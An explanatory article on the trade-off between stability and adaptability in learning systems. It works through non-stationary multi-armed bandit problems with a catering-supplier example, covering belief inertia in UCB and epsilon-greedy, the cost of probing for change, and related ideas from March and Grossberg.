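# The trade-off between stability and adaptability in AI systems under change and attack

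## What do stability and adaptability mean for a learning system?

A learning system is a program that uses the results of its earlier choices to make later ones. Its stability is its tendency to keep its behaviour when new evidence arrives. Its adaptability is how quickly it performs well again after its environment changes. These properties conflict. A spam filter that retrains on every message its users flag will catch a new kind of fraud early, but it will also learn from mistaken or malicious flags. Statisticians, organisation theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all studied this conflict, often under different names. The statistical version is the most exact, so the definitions here start from it.

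### Choosing between two suppliers

Suppose a catering service orders its bread each morning from one of two suppliers, A and B. It finds out whether the supplier it chose delivered on time, but not whether the other would have. A is on time on 80 per cent of days and B on 60 per cent, but the service does not know these figures.

This is a bandit problem, in which the learner chooses one of $K$ options ("arms") in each of $T$ rounds and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, 2015). Here $K$ is 2, and the reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one.

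Exploration means ordering from a supplier to learn about it, while exploitation means ordering from the one with the better record so far. A service that only exploits can settle on the worse supplier very early. Suppose it tries each supplier once and then always uses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, A is late on its trial day and B is punctual. A's average is then zero and B's stays above zero for ever, so the service never orders from A again.

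The cost of such mistakes is regret, the reward lost against a benchmark. While the on-time rates stay fixed, the natural benchmark is to order from A every day, and each order from B then costs 0.2 punctual deliveries on average. In general, if $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and that of arm $i$, and $N_T(i)$ is the number of times the learner chose arm $i$ in $T$ rounds, the expected regret is

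$$R_T=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_T(i)].$$

### Environments that change, and opponents who change them

An environment is stationary if its reward distributions stay fixed and non-stationary otherwise. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied one form of change, abrupt change, in which the distributions stay constant except for jumps at unknown rounds called breakpoints. The usual measure of difficulty in this setting is the number of breakpoints, $S$.

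Drift needs another measure, because an arm that worsens slightly every day has a breakpoint every day. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore capped the total movement of the mean rewards instead of the number of moves. If $\mu_t(i)$ is the mean reward of arm $i$ in round $t$, their variation budget $V$ requires

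$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\,|\mu_{t+1}(i)-\mu_t(i)|\le V.$$

If supplier A's punctuality falls overnight from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, the change uses up 0.4 of the budget. A fall of 0.4 of a percentage point a day for a hundred days uses up the same amount, but $S$ is 100 instead of 1.

Sometimes an opponent causes the change. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole environment in advance, as if someone had written down every punctual and every late day for both suppliers before the first order. An adaptive adversary reacts to what the learner does. For example, a supplier might deliver perfectly until the caterer stops checking its competitor, and then cut costs. Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. What the service would have earned by ordering from B is normally calculated from B's rewards on the days in question, but an adaptive supplier would have behaved differently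 if the orders had been different.

Once the best arm can change, the benchmark matters a good deal. Take 1,000 mornings. A is punctual 80 per cent of the time for the first 500 and 40 per cent for the rest, while B stays at 60 per cent throughout. Ordering from A every day yields 600 punctual deliveries on average, and so does ordering from B every day. A service that never leaves A therefore has zero regret against the best fixed arm, even though it spent half the period with the worse supplier. A service that used A first and moved to B twenty days after the change would collect 696, for a regret of *minus* 96. The sensible yardstick is the 700 deliveries available to someone who always knew which supplier was currently better. Regret against the best arm in each round is called dynamic regret:

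$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_i \mu_t(i)-\mathbb{E}[\mu_t(a_t)]\Big),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm the learner chose in round $t$. The service that stayed with A has a dynamic regret of 100, and the one that moved late has 4. Besbes and colleagues point out that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to $T$, so a guarantee of small regret against the best fixed arm may promise very little. From here on, "regret" means dynamic regret unless the text names another benchmark.

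Dynamic regret can grow even when a learner makes no mistakes, as Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) show with a small example in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*. Suppose A stays at 80 per cent, while B tosses a coin every morning to decide whether its van runs. The benchmark is calculated using the result of each toss, so it earns 1 on half the days and 0.8 on the others, or 0.9 on average. No real learner can predict the coin, so the best choice is to order from A and earn 0.8, and dynamic regret grows by 0.1 every day. But we can also describe the same B as a supplier that is always 50 per cent reliable, in which case nothing is changing and the regret is zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that "the reward distribution changes over time" is not a proper definition of non-stationarity, since the answer depends on how one writes the model down. They are right, but this matters less when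 changes are rare enough for a learner to find out about them. A large dynamic regret shows that a benchmark with perfect knowledge would have done much better, which does not by itself mean that another learner could have.

### Three rules for choosing

*Explore-then-commit* tries every arm $m$ times and then uses the winner for all remaining rounds:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{each arm in turn} & \text{if } t\le mK,\\ \arg\max_i \bar{x}_i & \text{if } t>mK,\end{cases}$$

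where $\bar{x}_i$ is arm $i$'s average reward in the trial. Burtini and colleagues call it $\epsilon$-first and note that web companies use it widely under the name of A/B testing. The difficulty lies in choosing $m$. With the original suppliers (80 and 60 per cent, no changes) and 1,000 mornings, five trials each lead the service to commit to the wrong supplier about one time in four, and the expected regret is about 50. Fifty trials each bring the chance of error down to a little over 1 per cent and the regret to about 12. With a hundred each the regret rises again, to about 20, because the trial itself now wastes more than it saves. The average also hides a wide spread: after a short trial the service loses either almost nothing or nearly 200 deliveries.

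*Epsilon-greedy* never finishes exploring. In each round it picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise exploits:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{a uniformly random arm} & \text{with probability } \epsilon,\\ \arg\max_i \bar{x}_i & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of all rewards from arm $i$ so far. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one order in twenty goes to the worse supplier even after the service has ranked the suppliers correctly. This loses 0.01 deliveries a day for as long as the service runs, so the regret is linear in $T$. Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time avoids this linear growth in a stationary environment. Burtini and colleagues give the schedule $\epsilon_t=\min\{1,\,cK/(d^2t)\}$, whose regret grows only like $\log T$, but the constant $d$ must be a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best. Setting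 $d$ therefore requires already knowing much of what the service uses the rule to find out.

*UCB*, for upper confidence bound, does away with the random picks. It chooses the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often. In the standard version, UCB1, the learner tries each arm once and then follows

$$a_t=\arg\max_i\left(\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}\right),$$

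where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried arm $i$. Suppose that after 100 mornings the service has ordered 80 times from A, with an average of 0.80, and 20 times from B, with an average of 0.60. A's score is 0.80 + 0.34 = 1.14 and B's is 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28, so the next order goes to B. If B's average stays where it is, about twelve more orders bring its score below A's. The logarithm makes the bonus of a neglected arm creep upwards, so UCB never gives up on an arm for good, though it returns at longer and longer intervals.

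For rewards between 0 and 1 in a stationary environment, UCB1's expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most

$$8\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln t}{\Delta_i}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

The rule's main attraction is that it needs no prior knowledge of the gaps. The bound is loose, though. For the two suppliers it is 277 after 1,000 mornings, when a service that always chose B would have lost only 200. But the bound does limit how fast the loss can grow. After 10,000 mornings it is about 369, while the worst possible loss is 2,000.

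All three results assume that the suppliers do not change. Burtini and colleagues prefer explore-then-commit to epsilon-greedy when the arms are stationary and the number of rounds is known in advance. Otherwise, they consider explore-then-commit more vulnerable because it does all its learning at the start.

### Three choices that "stability" can refer to

People who call a system stable may have any of three design choices in mind.

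One choice is how often to explore, which $\epsilon$, $m$ and the UCB bonus control. Another is how fast to forget. The averages above give a delivery from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's. Garivier and Moulines analyse two alternatives. A sliding window averages only over the last $\tau$ rounds, while a discount multiplies the weight of each past observation by a factor $\gamma<1$ every round. Besbes and colleagues treat this as a second trade-off, between remembering and forgetting, that appears only when the environment can change. An average over 20 deliveries from an 80 per cent supplier is typically off by about 9 percentage points, and an average over 500 by less than 2, but the supplier may have changed since the older deliveries. The remaining choice is whether to keep updating the system after deployment or fix its parameters before release.

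A system can be stable in one of these respects and changeable in another:

- **Little exploration, short memory.** The service always orders from the supplier with the better average over that supplier's last 20 deliveries. If A gets worse, it reacts within weeks. If B improves to 95 per cent, it gets no evidence of this unless a run of late deliveries from A happens to send it back to B. The short memory also means that twenty falsified delivery reports would replace everything it knows about A.
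- **Constant exploration, long memory.** The service uses epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon=0.1$ and averages over its whole history. It checks on B for ever. But if A drops from 80 to 40 per cent after 500 mornings, the service needs roughly 475 more orders from A before A's lifetime average sinks to B's 60.
- **Constant exploration, no updating.** The service runs a trial, writes the resulting averages into its ordering software and never revises them, while the software goes on sending a tenth of the orders to a random supplier. Its behaviour varies from day to day, and it pays the full price of exploring and learns nothing.

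A system can also update without forgetting. If a developer retrains a model every month on all the data ever collected, the system updates after deployment and discards nothing. A frozen system can still behave differently at different times. A language model with fixed weights responds to what a user writes during a conversation, then begins the next conversation from the same weights.

### Where the ideas come from

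March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) brought the pairing of exploration with exploitation to a wide audience outside statistics. He classed search, experimentation, risk taking and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. He argued that organisations drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding that they should, because its returns come sooner and are more certain, and because every gain in skill at a familiar activity increases the returns from it. An organisation that only exploits is likely to end up in what he called "suboptimal stable equilibria", where it is competent but worse off than it could be.

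March also built a simulation in which stability becomes harmful. Reality consists of 30 features, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about these features, and an official "code" of procedures and doctrine records the organisation's own beliefs. The members learn from the code, and the code adapts to the beliefs of those members who are more accurate than it is. In a fixed world everyone converges on the same beliefs, true or not. Those beliefs are *more* accurate if the members learn slowly, because the code can improve only while some members still disagree with it. March then let each feature flip with a probability of 2 per cent per period. The code's accuracy rose at first and then decayed to chance, because no members still disagreed with it. When he also replaced each member with a probability of 10 per cent per period, accuracy settled at a moderate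 level. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, and the benefit came entirely from their beliefs differing from the code.

Turnover in this model both brings in new beliefs (exploration) and removes old ones (forgetting), so the result cannot show which matters more. The model is also not a bandit problem, because nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. A later extension, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. It again found low turnover beneficial, and its results favoured choosing the policy-making group based on shorter records of individual performance, particularly when the environment changes rapidly.

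The other ancestor is the "stability-plasticity dilemma", a name that Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces to a paper he published in 1980. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things with further training. According to Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, any system that learns to recognise patterns has to be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, and stable enough that irrelevant or endlessly repeated events do not erode what it knows. They propose two subsystems. The first matches each input against the categories the network has already learned. By itself, they write, it would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it endlessly recoded the old ones. The second therefore detects a poor match, interrupts the first and starts a search for a better category or a new one. A single parameter, "vigilance",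 sets how poor the match has to be to trigger a search, and negative feedback after a mistake raises vigilance.

Grossberg worried about nearly the opposite danger from March. In the bandit problem and in March's organisation, old evidence does harm because it is no longer true. In Grossberg's leading example, a person who learns a new friend's face should not forget the faces of their family, since that knowledge is as valid as before. In a network, such a loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Whether a system should forget therefore depends on whether its old knowledge still holds, and Grossberg accepts that in some kinds of learning it does not. The motor commands that suited an infant's arm would misdirect an adult's, and he writes that forgetting is a good property in this case.

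## Why does a system that exploits what it has learned fail after a change?

A learner that exploits what it has learned can miss a change when an option it isn't trying improves. Even when it observes a change, it can keep the same ranking of options because it averages the new evidence with a much larger amount of old evidence. More exploration helps it detect unseen improvements, but may do nothing about the weight of old evidence.

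The catering service can suffer from either problem if supplier B improves from 60 to 95 per cent while A stays at 80. If the service never orders from B, discarding its old records of B would not help, because it has no new ones to replace them. If it has instead used epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon=0.1$ for 500 mornings, it has about 26 deliveries from B on record and needs about 35 more at the new rate before B's average reaches A's. It orders from B on only one morning in twenty, so this takes about 700 mornings.

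Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, call this kind of delay belief inertia: observations from before a change fix the order in which an algorithm ranks the arms, and reversing that order can take a great deal of new evidence. Proofs that learners must lose something in a changing environment usually alter an arm during a period when the learner rarely tries it. Mendelson and Tadmor ask *why* the learner rarely tries it, and their answer is often the accumulated history. (They offer the term as a description of particular algorithms and do not claim that every learner behaves this way.)

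For each of explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy and UCB, there is an environment with a single breakpoint in which the rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Noisy observations cannot explain these failures, because the rewards are deterministic and each arm always returns exactly its mean.

### Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy

The failure is easy to see in explore-then-commit, where a learner tries each arm a fixed number of times and then keeps choosing the one that did best. Suppose it tries each of two arms ten times. During those 20 rounds, arm 1 gives a reward of 0 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1, so the learner commits to arm 2. The rewards then swap at round 21. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 10 in reward during the trial and 980 afterwards. In general, it loses $T-m$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $m$ is the number of trials per arm. A longer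 trial gives little protection, because the change can always come just after it ends. Even if the trial fills all 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 500, because it spends half of them on the worse arm.

Mendelson and Tadmor concede that this is unsurprising. Perhaps less obviously, the learner would do no better if it kept its averages up to date but still never explored. Arm 2 has already given ten rewards of 1. After 90 zeros in a row its average is 0.1, and after 980 it is about 0.01. Arm 1's average, from its ten trials, is exactly 0. Arm 2 therefore still has the higher average, and the learner keeps choosing it to the end.

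The effect of old evidence is easiest to measure in epsilon-greedy, which does keep exploring. In Mendelson and Tadmor's construction, arm 1 always pays 0.5, while arm 2 pays 0 before the change and 1 after it. With two arms and $\epsilon=0.1$, the learner explores arm 2 in 5 per cent of rounds. If the change comes after 5,000 rounds, the learner has recorded about 251 zeros for arm 2, including one from trying each arm once at the start. It then needs 251 rewards of 1 to raise arm 2's average to 0.5, which takes about 5,020 rounds at that rate of exploration.

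The general formula shows why a different $\epsilon$ would barely help. If $N$ is the number of rounds before the change and $p=\epsilon/K$ is the probability of exploring arm 2 in any one round, the learner stores about $1+Np$ zeros and then waits about

$$\frac{1+Np}{p}=N+\frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

rounds. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the wait is 5,200 rounds, and with $\epsilon=0.5$ it is 5,004. A learner that explores more collects the new evidence faster, but it has also collected more of the old evidence that now misleads it. The delay is roughly as long as the history.

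During the 5,020 rounds, the learner with $\epsilon=0.1$ chooses arm 1 about 95 per cent of the time and gives up 0.5 each time, for a total of about 2,400. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that epsilon-greedy's worst-case regret with one breakpoint is at least $T/8$ for every value of $\epsilon$. Their proof uses the fact that the number of times the learner explores arm 2 has the same distribution in the $N$ rounds before the change as in the $N$ rounds after it. So with probability at least 1/2, the new rewards are too few to outweigh the earlier zeros.

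The argument applies to a constant $\epsilon$. Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time avoids linear regret in a stationary environment, but it can make the delay far longer. Suppose the learner explores in every round up to round 100 and with probability $100/t$ in each later round $t$. By round 5,000 it has stored about as many zeros as before, roughly 247, but it explores so rarely that it would not collect as many new rewards until around round 700,000.

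### How UCB can lock onto the worse arm

UCB ought to be harder to fool, since its bonus favours whichever arm it has neglected. Mendelson and Tadmor first treat a version that knows the number of rounds in advance and uses $\ln T$ where UCB1 has $\ln t$, so that the index of arm $i$ is

$$\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_i}}.$$

Suppose a learner has two arms and 10,000 rounds. For the first 1,000 rounds, both arms give a reward of 0. Both averages stay at zero, so the learner always picks the arm it has tried less often, and after 1,000 rounds it has tried each arm 500 times. Both indices are now $\sqrt{18.42/500}$, or 0.192. From the next round on, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0.192. The indices are tied, so the learner picks at random. If it picks arm 1, it stays there and loses no reward, but if it picks arm 2, it never tries arm 1 again.

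To see why, let $s$ be the share of arm 2's record that dates from before the change. After $x$ further trials, $s=500/(500+x)$. The old rewards were all zero, so arm 2's average is $0.192(1-s)$. Its bonus has shrunk from 0.192 to $0.192\sqrt{s}$. Its index is therefore

$$0.192\,(1-s)+0.192\sqrt{s}=0.192\,(1+\sqrt{s}-s).$$

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, so this index is always above 0.192, which is where arm 1's index has remained. Since the change, arm 2's average has always gained more in total than its bonus has lost, although the index peaks at 1,500 trials and then slowly declines:

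| Trials of arm 2 since the change | Average | Bonus | Index of arm 2 | Index of arm 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.1917 | 0.1921 | 0.1919 |
| 500 | 0.0960 | 0.1357 | 0.2317 | 0.1919 |
| 1,500 | 0.1440 | 0.0960 | 0.2400 | 0.1919 |
| 9,000 | 0.1819 | 0.0440 | 0.2259 | 0.1919 |

The learner loses 0.808 in each of the remaining 9,000 rounds, for a total of about 7,270. This happens only when the random choice is arm 2, so the expected loss is half that. More generally, Mendelson and Tadmor show that the worst-case regret exceeds $\frac{3}{10}(1-1/K)\,T$ whenever $T$ is larger than $32K\ln T$.

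The learner misses arm 1's improvement because the 500 old zeros have reduced that arm's bonus so much that arm 2, though mediocre, can keep a higher index. One trial of arm 1 in the round after the unlucky draw would have raised its index to 0.1937, enough to overtake arm 2 and keep the learner on arm 1 from then on.

Under UCB1 itself, the bonus of a neglected arm grows slowly, but not enough to bring the learner back to arm 1 within the 10,000 rounds. The lock holds as long as arm 2's average exceeds the difference between the two bonuses. That difference contains the factor $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, which is never larger than the $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ for which the lock already holds. If the same rewards continued, UCB1 would return to arm 1 at around round 60,000 with these numbers.

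The result does not depend on arm 2's reward being exactly 0.192. In the version with a known horizon, any reward above about 0.156 for arm 2 keeps the learner there until the end, though the loss shrinks as the reward approaches 1. With a reward of 0.1, the learner leaves arm 2 after about 90 rounds, with a loss of about 80. The absence of noise matters much more. Suppose arm 2 gave a reward of 1 in 19.2 per cent of rounds and nothing in the others. Its first draw after the change would then give nothing four times out of five, its index would fall just below arm 1's, and the learner would try arm 1 next. The epsilon-greedy delay is more robust because it comes from averaging and does not depend on the result of one particular draw.

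### One simulation, two very different reactions

Garivier and Moulines ran UCB1 in a simulation of 10,000 rounds with three arms. Arm 1 has an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and arm 2's is always lower. Arm 3's average reward starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and falls back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB1 switched to arm 3 very soon after the rise, but took a very long time to return to arm 1 after the fall.

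Garivier and Moulines attribute the fast reaction to the wide confidence interval around arm 3 at round 3,000. The learner had tried this arm relatively rarely, so its bonus was still large. A rough calculation from UCB1's formula gives about 480 trials of arm 3 by then, compared with about 2,300 of arm 1. UCB1 also tends to keep the indices of all arms nearly equal, because it always tries the arm with the highest index, which lowers that arm's bonus. Once arm 3 began to yield 0.9, a few trials were enough to put it ahead, and further trials raised its average faster than they reduced its bonus. The same mechanism causes the lock in Mendelson and Tadmor's example, but here it favours the better arm.

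The slow reaction is mostly a matter of averages. Between the breakpoints the learner collects about 2,000 rewards from arm 3 with an average of 0.9. If $n$ is the number of further trials at 0.4 that bring this average down to arm 1's 0.5, then

$$\frac{2{,}000\times 0.9+0.4\,n}{2{,}000+n}=0.5,$$

which gives $n=8{,}000$. Only 5,000 rounds are left. This ignores the bonuses and the early trials of arm 3 at 0.4, both of which speed up the return. Including them, with the standard UCB1 bonus, reduces the figure to roughly 4,700, which is still nearly all of the remaining time.

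So the learner observes the fall from the first round but hardly responds to it. The delay also depends on how good arm 3 used to be. If its average reward between the breakpoints had been 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same equation would give 4,000 trials instead of 8,000. The loss is modest in this case, though, because each round on arm 3 after the fall loses only 0.1. Even a learner that never switched back to the better arm would lose 500 in total. A learner that failed to notice the rise would have lost 0.4 a round.

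UCB1 also did badly in the simulations of *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025), where a version of UCB that discards old observations consistently outperformed it.

### When the damage is smaller

A single breakpoint does not make the linear losses in Mendelson and Tadmor's constructions unavoidable. These three rules suffer them, but rules designed for changing environments have much lower worst-case regret on the same problem. No rule avoids losses entirely. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) explains that a policy stable enough to avoid false alarms may react too slowly to a real change. An environment that changes at the worst possible moment for a particular rule is also a poor guide to what usually happens.

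Inertia has less time to build up in a short run. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) studied software that chooses how a cluster of graphics processors exchanges data, and tested learning rules by replaying measured transmission times. Each run had 100 rounds, and in one test the fastest method suddenly became the slowest. UCB1 lost 6.6 per cent relative to always using the fastest method, compared with 50.9 per cent for explore-then-commit and 45 per cent for a fixed model that never learned.

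That result fits the account above, since UCB1 had fewer than 100 observations to overcome and the change affected the method it was using. However, it is weak evidence that a short history is enough, because Shteingart and colleagues used a modified UCB1 with a much smaller bonus and a different way of averaging. A softmax rule, which picks methods at random but favours those with better averages, lost 31.6 per cent over the same 100 rounds.

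The direction of the change matters too. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studied arms whose rewards can fall but never rise. Its practical example was Yahoo's front page, where the share of readers who clicked on news articles tended to decline between six in the evening and six in the morning.

Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, calculates a UCB index for an arm from its last reward, its last two, its last three and so on up to its full record, then uses the lowest. Suppose an arm's first 500 rewards averaged 0.8 and its next 100 averaged 0.4. With UCB1's bonus, its index is about 0.88 on the full record but 0.76 on the latest 100 rewards, so RAW-UCB uses 0.76 or less. Using the lowest index is safe as long as rewards never rise, because the average of any past stretch is then at least as high as the arm's next reward, apart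 from noise, which the bonus allows for. Seznec and colleagues prove that RAW-UCB's regret grows only logarithmically on each stationary stretch when the gaps between the arms are fixed, and the algorithm does not need the number of breakpoints in advance.

If rewards can rise, past rewards no longer limit future ones, and the guarantee fails. The difficult environment leaves the best arm unchanged and temporarily raises a worse one above it, so the learner cannot detect the change from the rewards of its usual choice. Garivier and Moulines likewise note that a learner can miss breakpoints on arms it rarely plays. The less often the learner tries the worse arm, the longer the improvement can go unnoticed.

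## What does readiness for change cost while nothing changes?

A learner can notice an improvement in an arm it has given up on only by trying that arm again, and until the arm improves, every such trial loses reward. Garivier and Moulines turned this observation into a theorem. Take any policy, meaning any rule for choosing arms, and let $R_0$ be its expected regret in a stationary problem. Then there is a version of the same problem with two breakpoints in which its expected regret $R_1$ satisfies

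$$R_1\ge c\,\frac{T}{R_0}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the reward distributions but not on $T$. (The theorem leaves out policies that almost never try the weak arm and policies that try it in a large share of rounds. These lose at least order $\sqrt T$ in any case.)

Lowering the stationary regret $R_0$ raises the lower bound on $R_1$, the regret after a change. When $R_0$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the bound on $R_1$ is too, so no policy can keep both below that order. A policy with logarithmic stationary regret, such as UCB, can lose order $T/\log T$ after a change. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T/\ln T$ is about 72,000.

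Belief inertia plays no part in this result, which applies just as much to a learner that discards outdated evidence perfectly.

### How the proof works

Suppose the weak arm's mean is $\Delta$ below the best arm's, and the policy tries the weak arm $N$ times on average over $T$ rounds. The policy's stationary regret is then at least $\Delta N$. If the $T$ rounds are divided into blocks of equal length, with $T = 10{,}000$, $N = 100$ and 100 blocks, the policy tries the weak arm at most once on average in at least one block. Garivier and Moulines change the environment only in such a block, raising the weak arm's mean to $\delta$ above the best arm's when the block starts and returning it to its original value when the block ends.

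Before the block, the learner's experience is the same as in the stationary problem. Inside the block, only the weak arm's rewards differ, and the learner was going to sample that arm only about once. A single noisy reward is poor evidence of a change, so the learner mostly carries on as before and loses $\delta$ in each round it doesn't use the improved arm. Since the block lasts about $T/N$ rounds, the loss is of order $\delta T/N$. Because $N$ is at most $R_0/\Delta$, this is at least of order $\delta\Delta T/R_0$.

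The step that needs care is the claim that little evidence leads to little change in behaviour. Garivier and Moulines measure evidence by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weak arm's old and new reward distributions, a number that is larger when samples tell the two apart more easily. If this divergence is $\alpha$ and a block has $\tau$ rounds, the improvement can raise the expected use of the weak arm in that block by at most

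$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha N\tau}{T}}.$$

A longer block gives the learner more time to discover that an arm has improved, but also more reward to lose if it doesn't. The best block length for the proof makes the square root equal to 4/3. The learner then uses the improved arm in at most about two thirds of the block, plus the few times it would have tried that arm anyway, and does not use it in the rest.

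Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2020 textbook gives a version of the lower bound with an explicit constant. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) restates and proves it. The setting has two arms with a gap of $\Delta$ between their mean rewards, and normally distributed noise with variance 1. If a policy's stationary regret $R_0$ grows more slowly than $T$, then for large enough $T$ there is an environment with at most two breakpoints where its regret is at least $T/(22R_0)$.

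The proof uses about $2\Delta R_0$ blocks, so in the chosen block the learner tries the weak arm at most $1/(2\Delta^2)$ times on average, or eight times when the gap is 0.25. The weak arm then improves by 0.5, which shifts the average of eight rewards by only 1.4 standard errors. A learner that switched arms after a shift this small would often switch when nothing had changed.

In this version the learner still loses order $\sqrt T$, even though the two arms are always at least $\Delta$ apart, before and after a change. Bounds of order $\sqrt T$ also exist for stationary problems, but Garivier and Moulines point out that those let the arms move closer together as $T$ grows, until the learner can hardly tell them apart.

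The constant 22 makes the bound weak for short runs. With a stationary regret of 25, it guarantees a loss of only 18 over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 1,800 over a million.

In Garivier and Moulines' simulation with three arms, plain UCB1 did better before the first breakpoint than the versions of UCB that discard or discount old rewards.

### What it costs with two arms

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, preprint, October 2026) works out the trade-off between the two kinds of regret in a case simple enough to calculate by hand. A favourite arm always gives a reward of exactly 0.5, and $n$ challengers each give $0.5-g$. Either nothing changes, or one challenger's reward rises to $0.5+g$ at some round and stays there. The learner knows all of this in advance, except whether a challenger will improve, which one and when. There is no noise, so trying the improved challenger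 once reveals the change.

Zhang's policy probes a randomly chosen challenger with probability $p$ in each round and otherwise uses the favourite. When it finds an improved challenger, it switches to it for good. If nothing changes, the probes cost $gpT$ on average. If a challenger improves, the policy needs about $n/p$ rounds to find it and loses a further $g$ in each of them, so that

$$R_1\le gpT+g\min\{T,\,n/p\}.$$

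With one challenger, $g=1/4$ and $T=10{,}000$, the figures are:

| Rounds spent probing | Regret if nothing changes | Regret if the other arm improves, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 252.5 |
| 1% | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 250 | 252.5 |

At 0.1 per cent, nearly all of the loss after an improvement comes from waiting to discover it, while at 10 per cent it comes from the probes. The last figure is also the most pessimistic of the four, because it assumes the arm improves near the end, after the learner has made almost all its probes. If the arm improved halfway through, the learner would stop probing soon afterwards and lose about 127.

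The best row for an operator depends on how likely an improvement is, so the theorem alone does not settle the choice. If we take the worst-case figures at face value, probing in 1 per cent of rounds does better on average than probing in 0.1 per cent only if the chance of an improvement is above 10 per cent. But probing in 0.1 per cent of rounds does better than never probing as soon as the chance is above about 1 in 900. A learner that probes very rarely is therefore much better off than one that never probes, and it loses very little by probing.

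Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this exchange by more than a constant factor. If a policy may lose at most $r$ while nothing changes, its worst-case regret when one challenger improves is of order

$$\min\left\{gT,\; g\sqrt{nT}+\frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\right\}.$$

The fraction is the loss from discovering the improvement late, and it shrinks as the allowance $r$ grows. The term $g\sqrt{nT}$ remains however much the learner probes. If the improvement comes in the last round, a policy that loses a lot while nothing changes will already have lost that amount.

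Readiness costs more when there are more challengers, because the probes have to cover all of them. With nine challengers instead of one, the best probing rate in the example rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the cost if nothing changes rises from 25 to 75, and the bound for an improvement rises from 50 to 150.

The policy works only because the learner knows what an improvement looks like and that there will be at most one. Zhang extends it to an improvement that later disappears, but not to several improvements or to noisy rewards. The lower bound also applies to more general learners, because they could face the same environments. Zhang presents the trade-off as classical. The preprint adds a proof for rewards without noise, where Garivier and Moulines' argument does not apply because one observation is enough to detect a change. Even a learner with perfect measurements therefore has to give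 up some reward to check for changes.

Noise adds to the bill. Jones and colleagues give a rough calculation, which ignores constants and logarithms, for a learner that needs about $1/\Delta^2$ trials to recognise a change of size $\Delta$. With one worse arm and $S$ breakpoints, probing costs $pT\Delta$ and late discovery costs $S\Delta/(p\Delta^2)$. The two are equal when

$$p=\frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{S}{T}}.$$

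For a gap of 0.25, one breakpoint and 10,000 rounds, this gives a probing rate of 4 per cent and a loss of about 100 on each side, compared with 1 per cent and 25 without noise. With nine breakpoints, the rate is 12 per cent and each loss is about 300. Setting the rate this way requires a rough estimate of the number of breakpoints.

### When readiness costs less

The theorem relies on a change that the learner cannot detect from the arm it is using. If snow delays both the caterer's suppliers, the service learns of it from its ordinary orders and incurs no extra regret. Zhang cites a rule called ADR-bandit that handles such changes while keeping its stationary regret logarithmic, provided that the changes are detectable and appear across all the arms.

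*Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) identifies another exception for rewards that change gradually. Regret can grow more slowly if there is a "safe arm", whose total shortfall against the best arm stays small over every stretch of time. A hidden and lasting improvement in another arm can leave no safe arm, because the previously best arm falls behind after the change and the improved arm was behind before it.

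Knowing how large a change can be also helps. Suppose the caterer's suppliers start at their usual 80 and 60 per cent, and neither rate can move by more than 5 percentage points in total. At worst, A falls to 75 and B rises to 65, so the service never needs to check B again. Zhang uses this idea in a policy that is given the variation budget $V$. When rewards have no noise, the policy can try each arm once and permanently drop every arm more than $2V$ below the best. For budgets of at most 1, the resulting regret is of order $K+V\sqrt{KT}$. Ignoring constants, with two arms and 10,000 rounds this is about 143 for a budget of 1 and 16 for a budget of 0.1.

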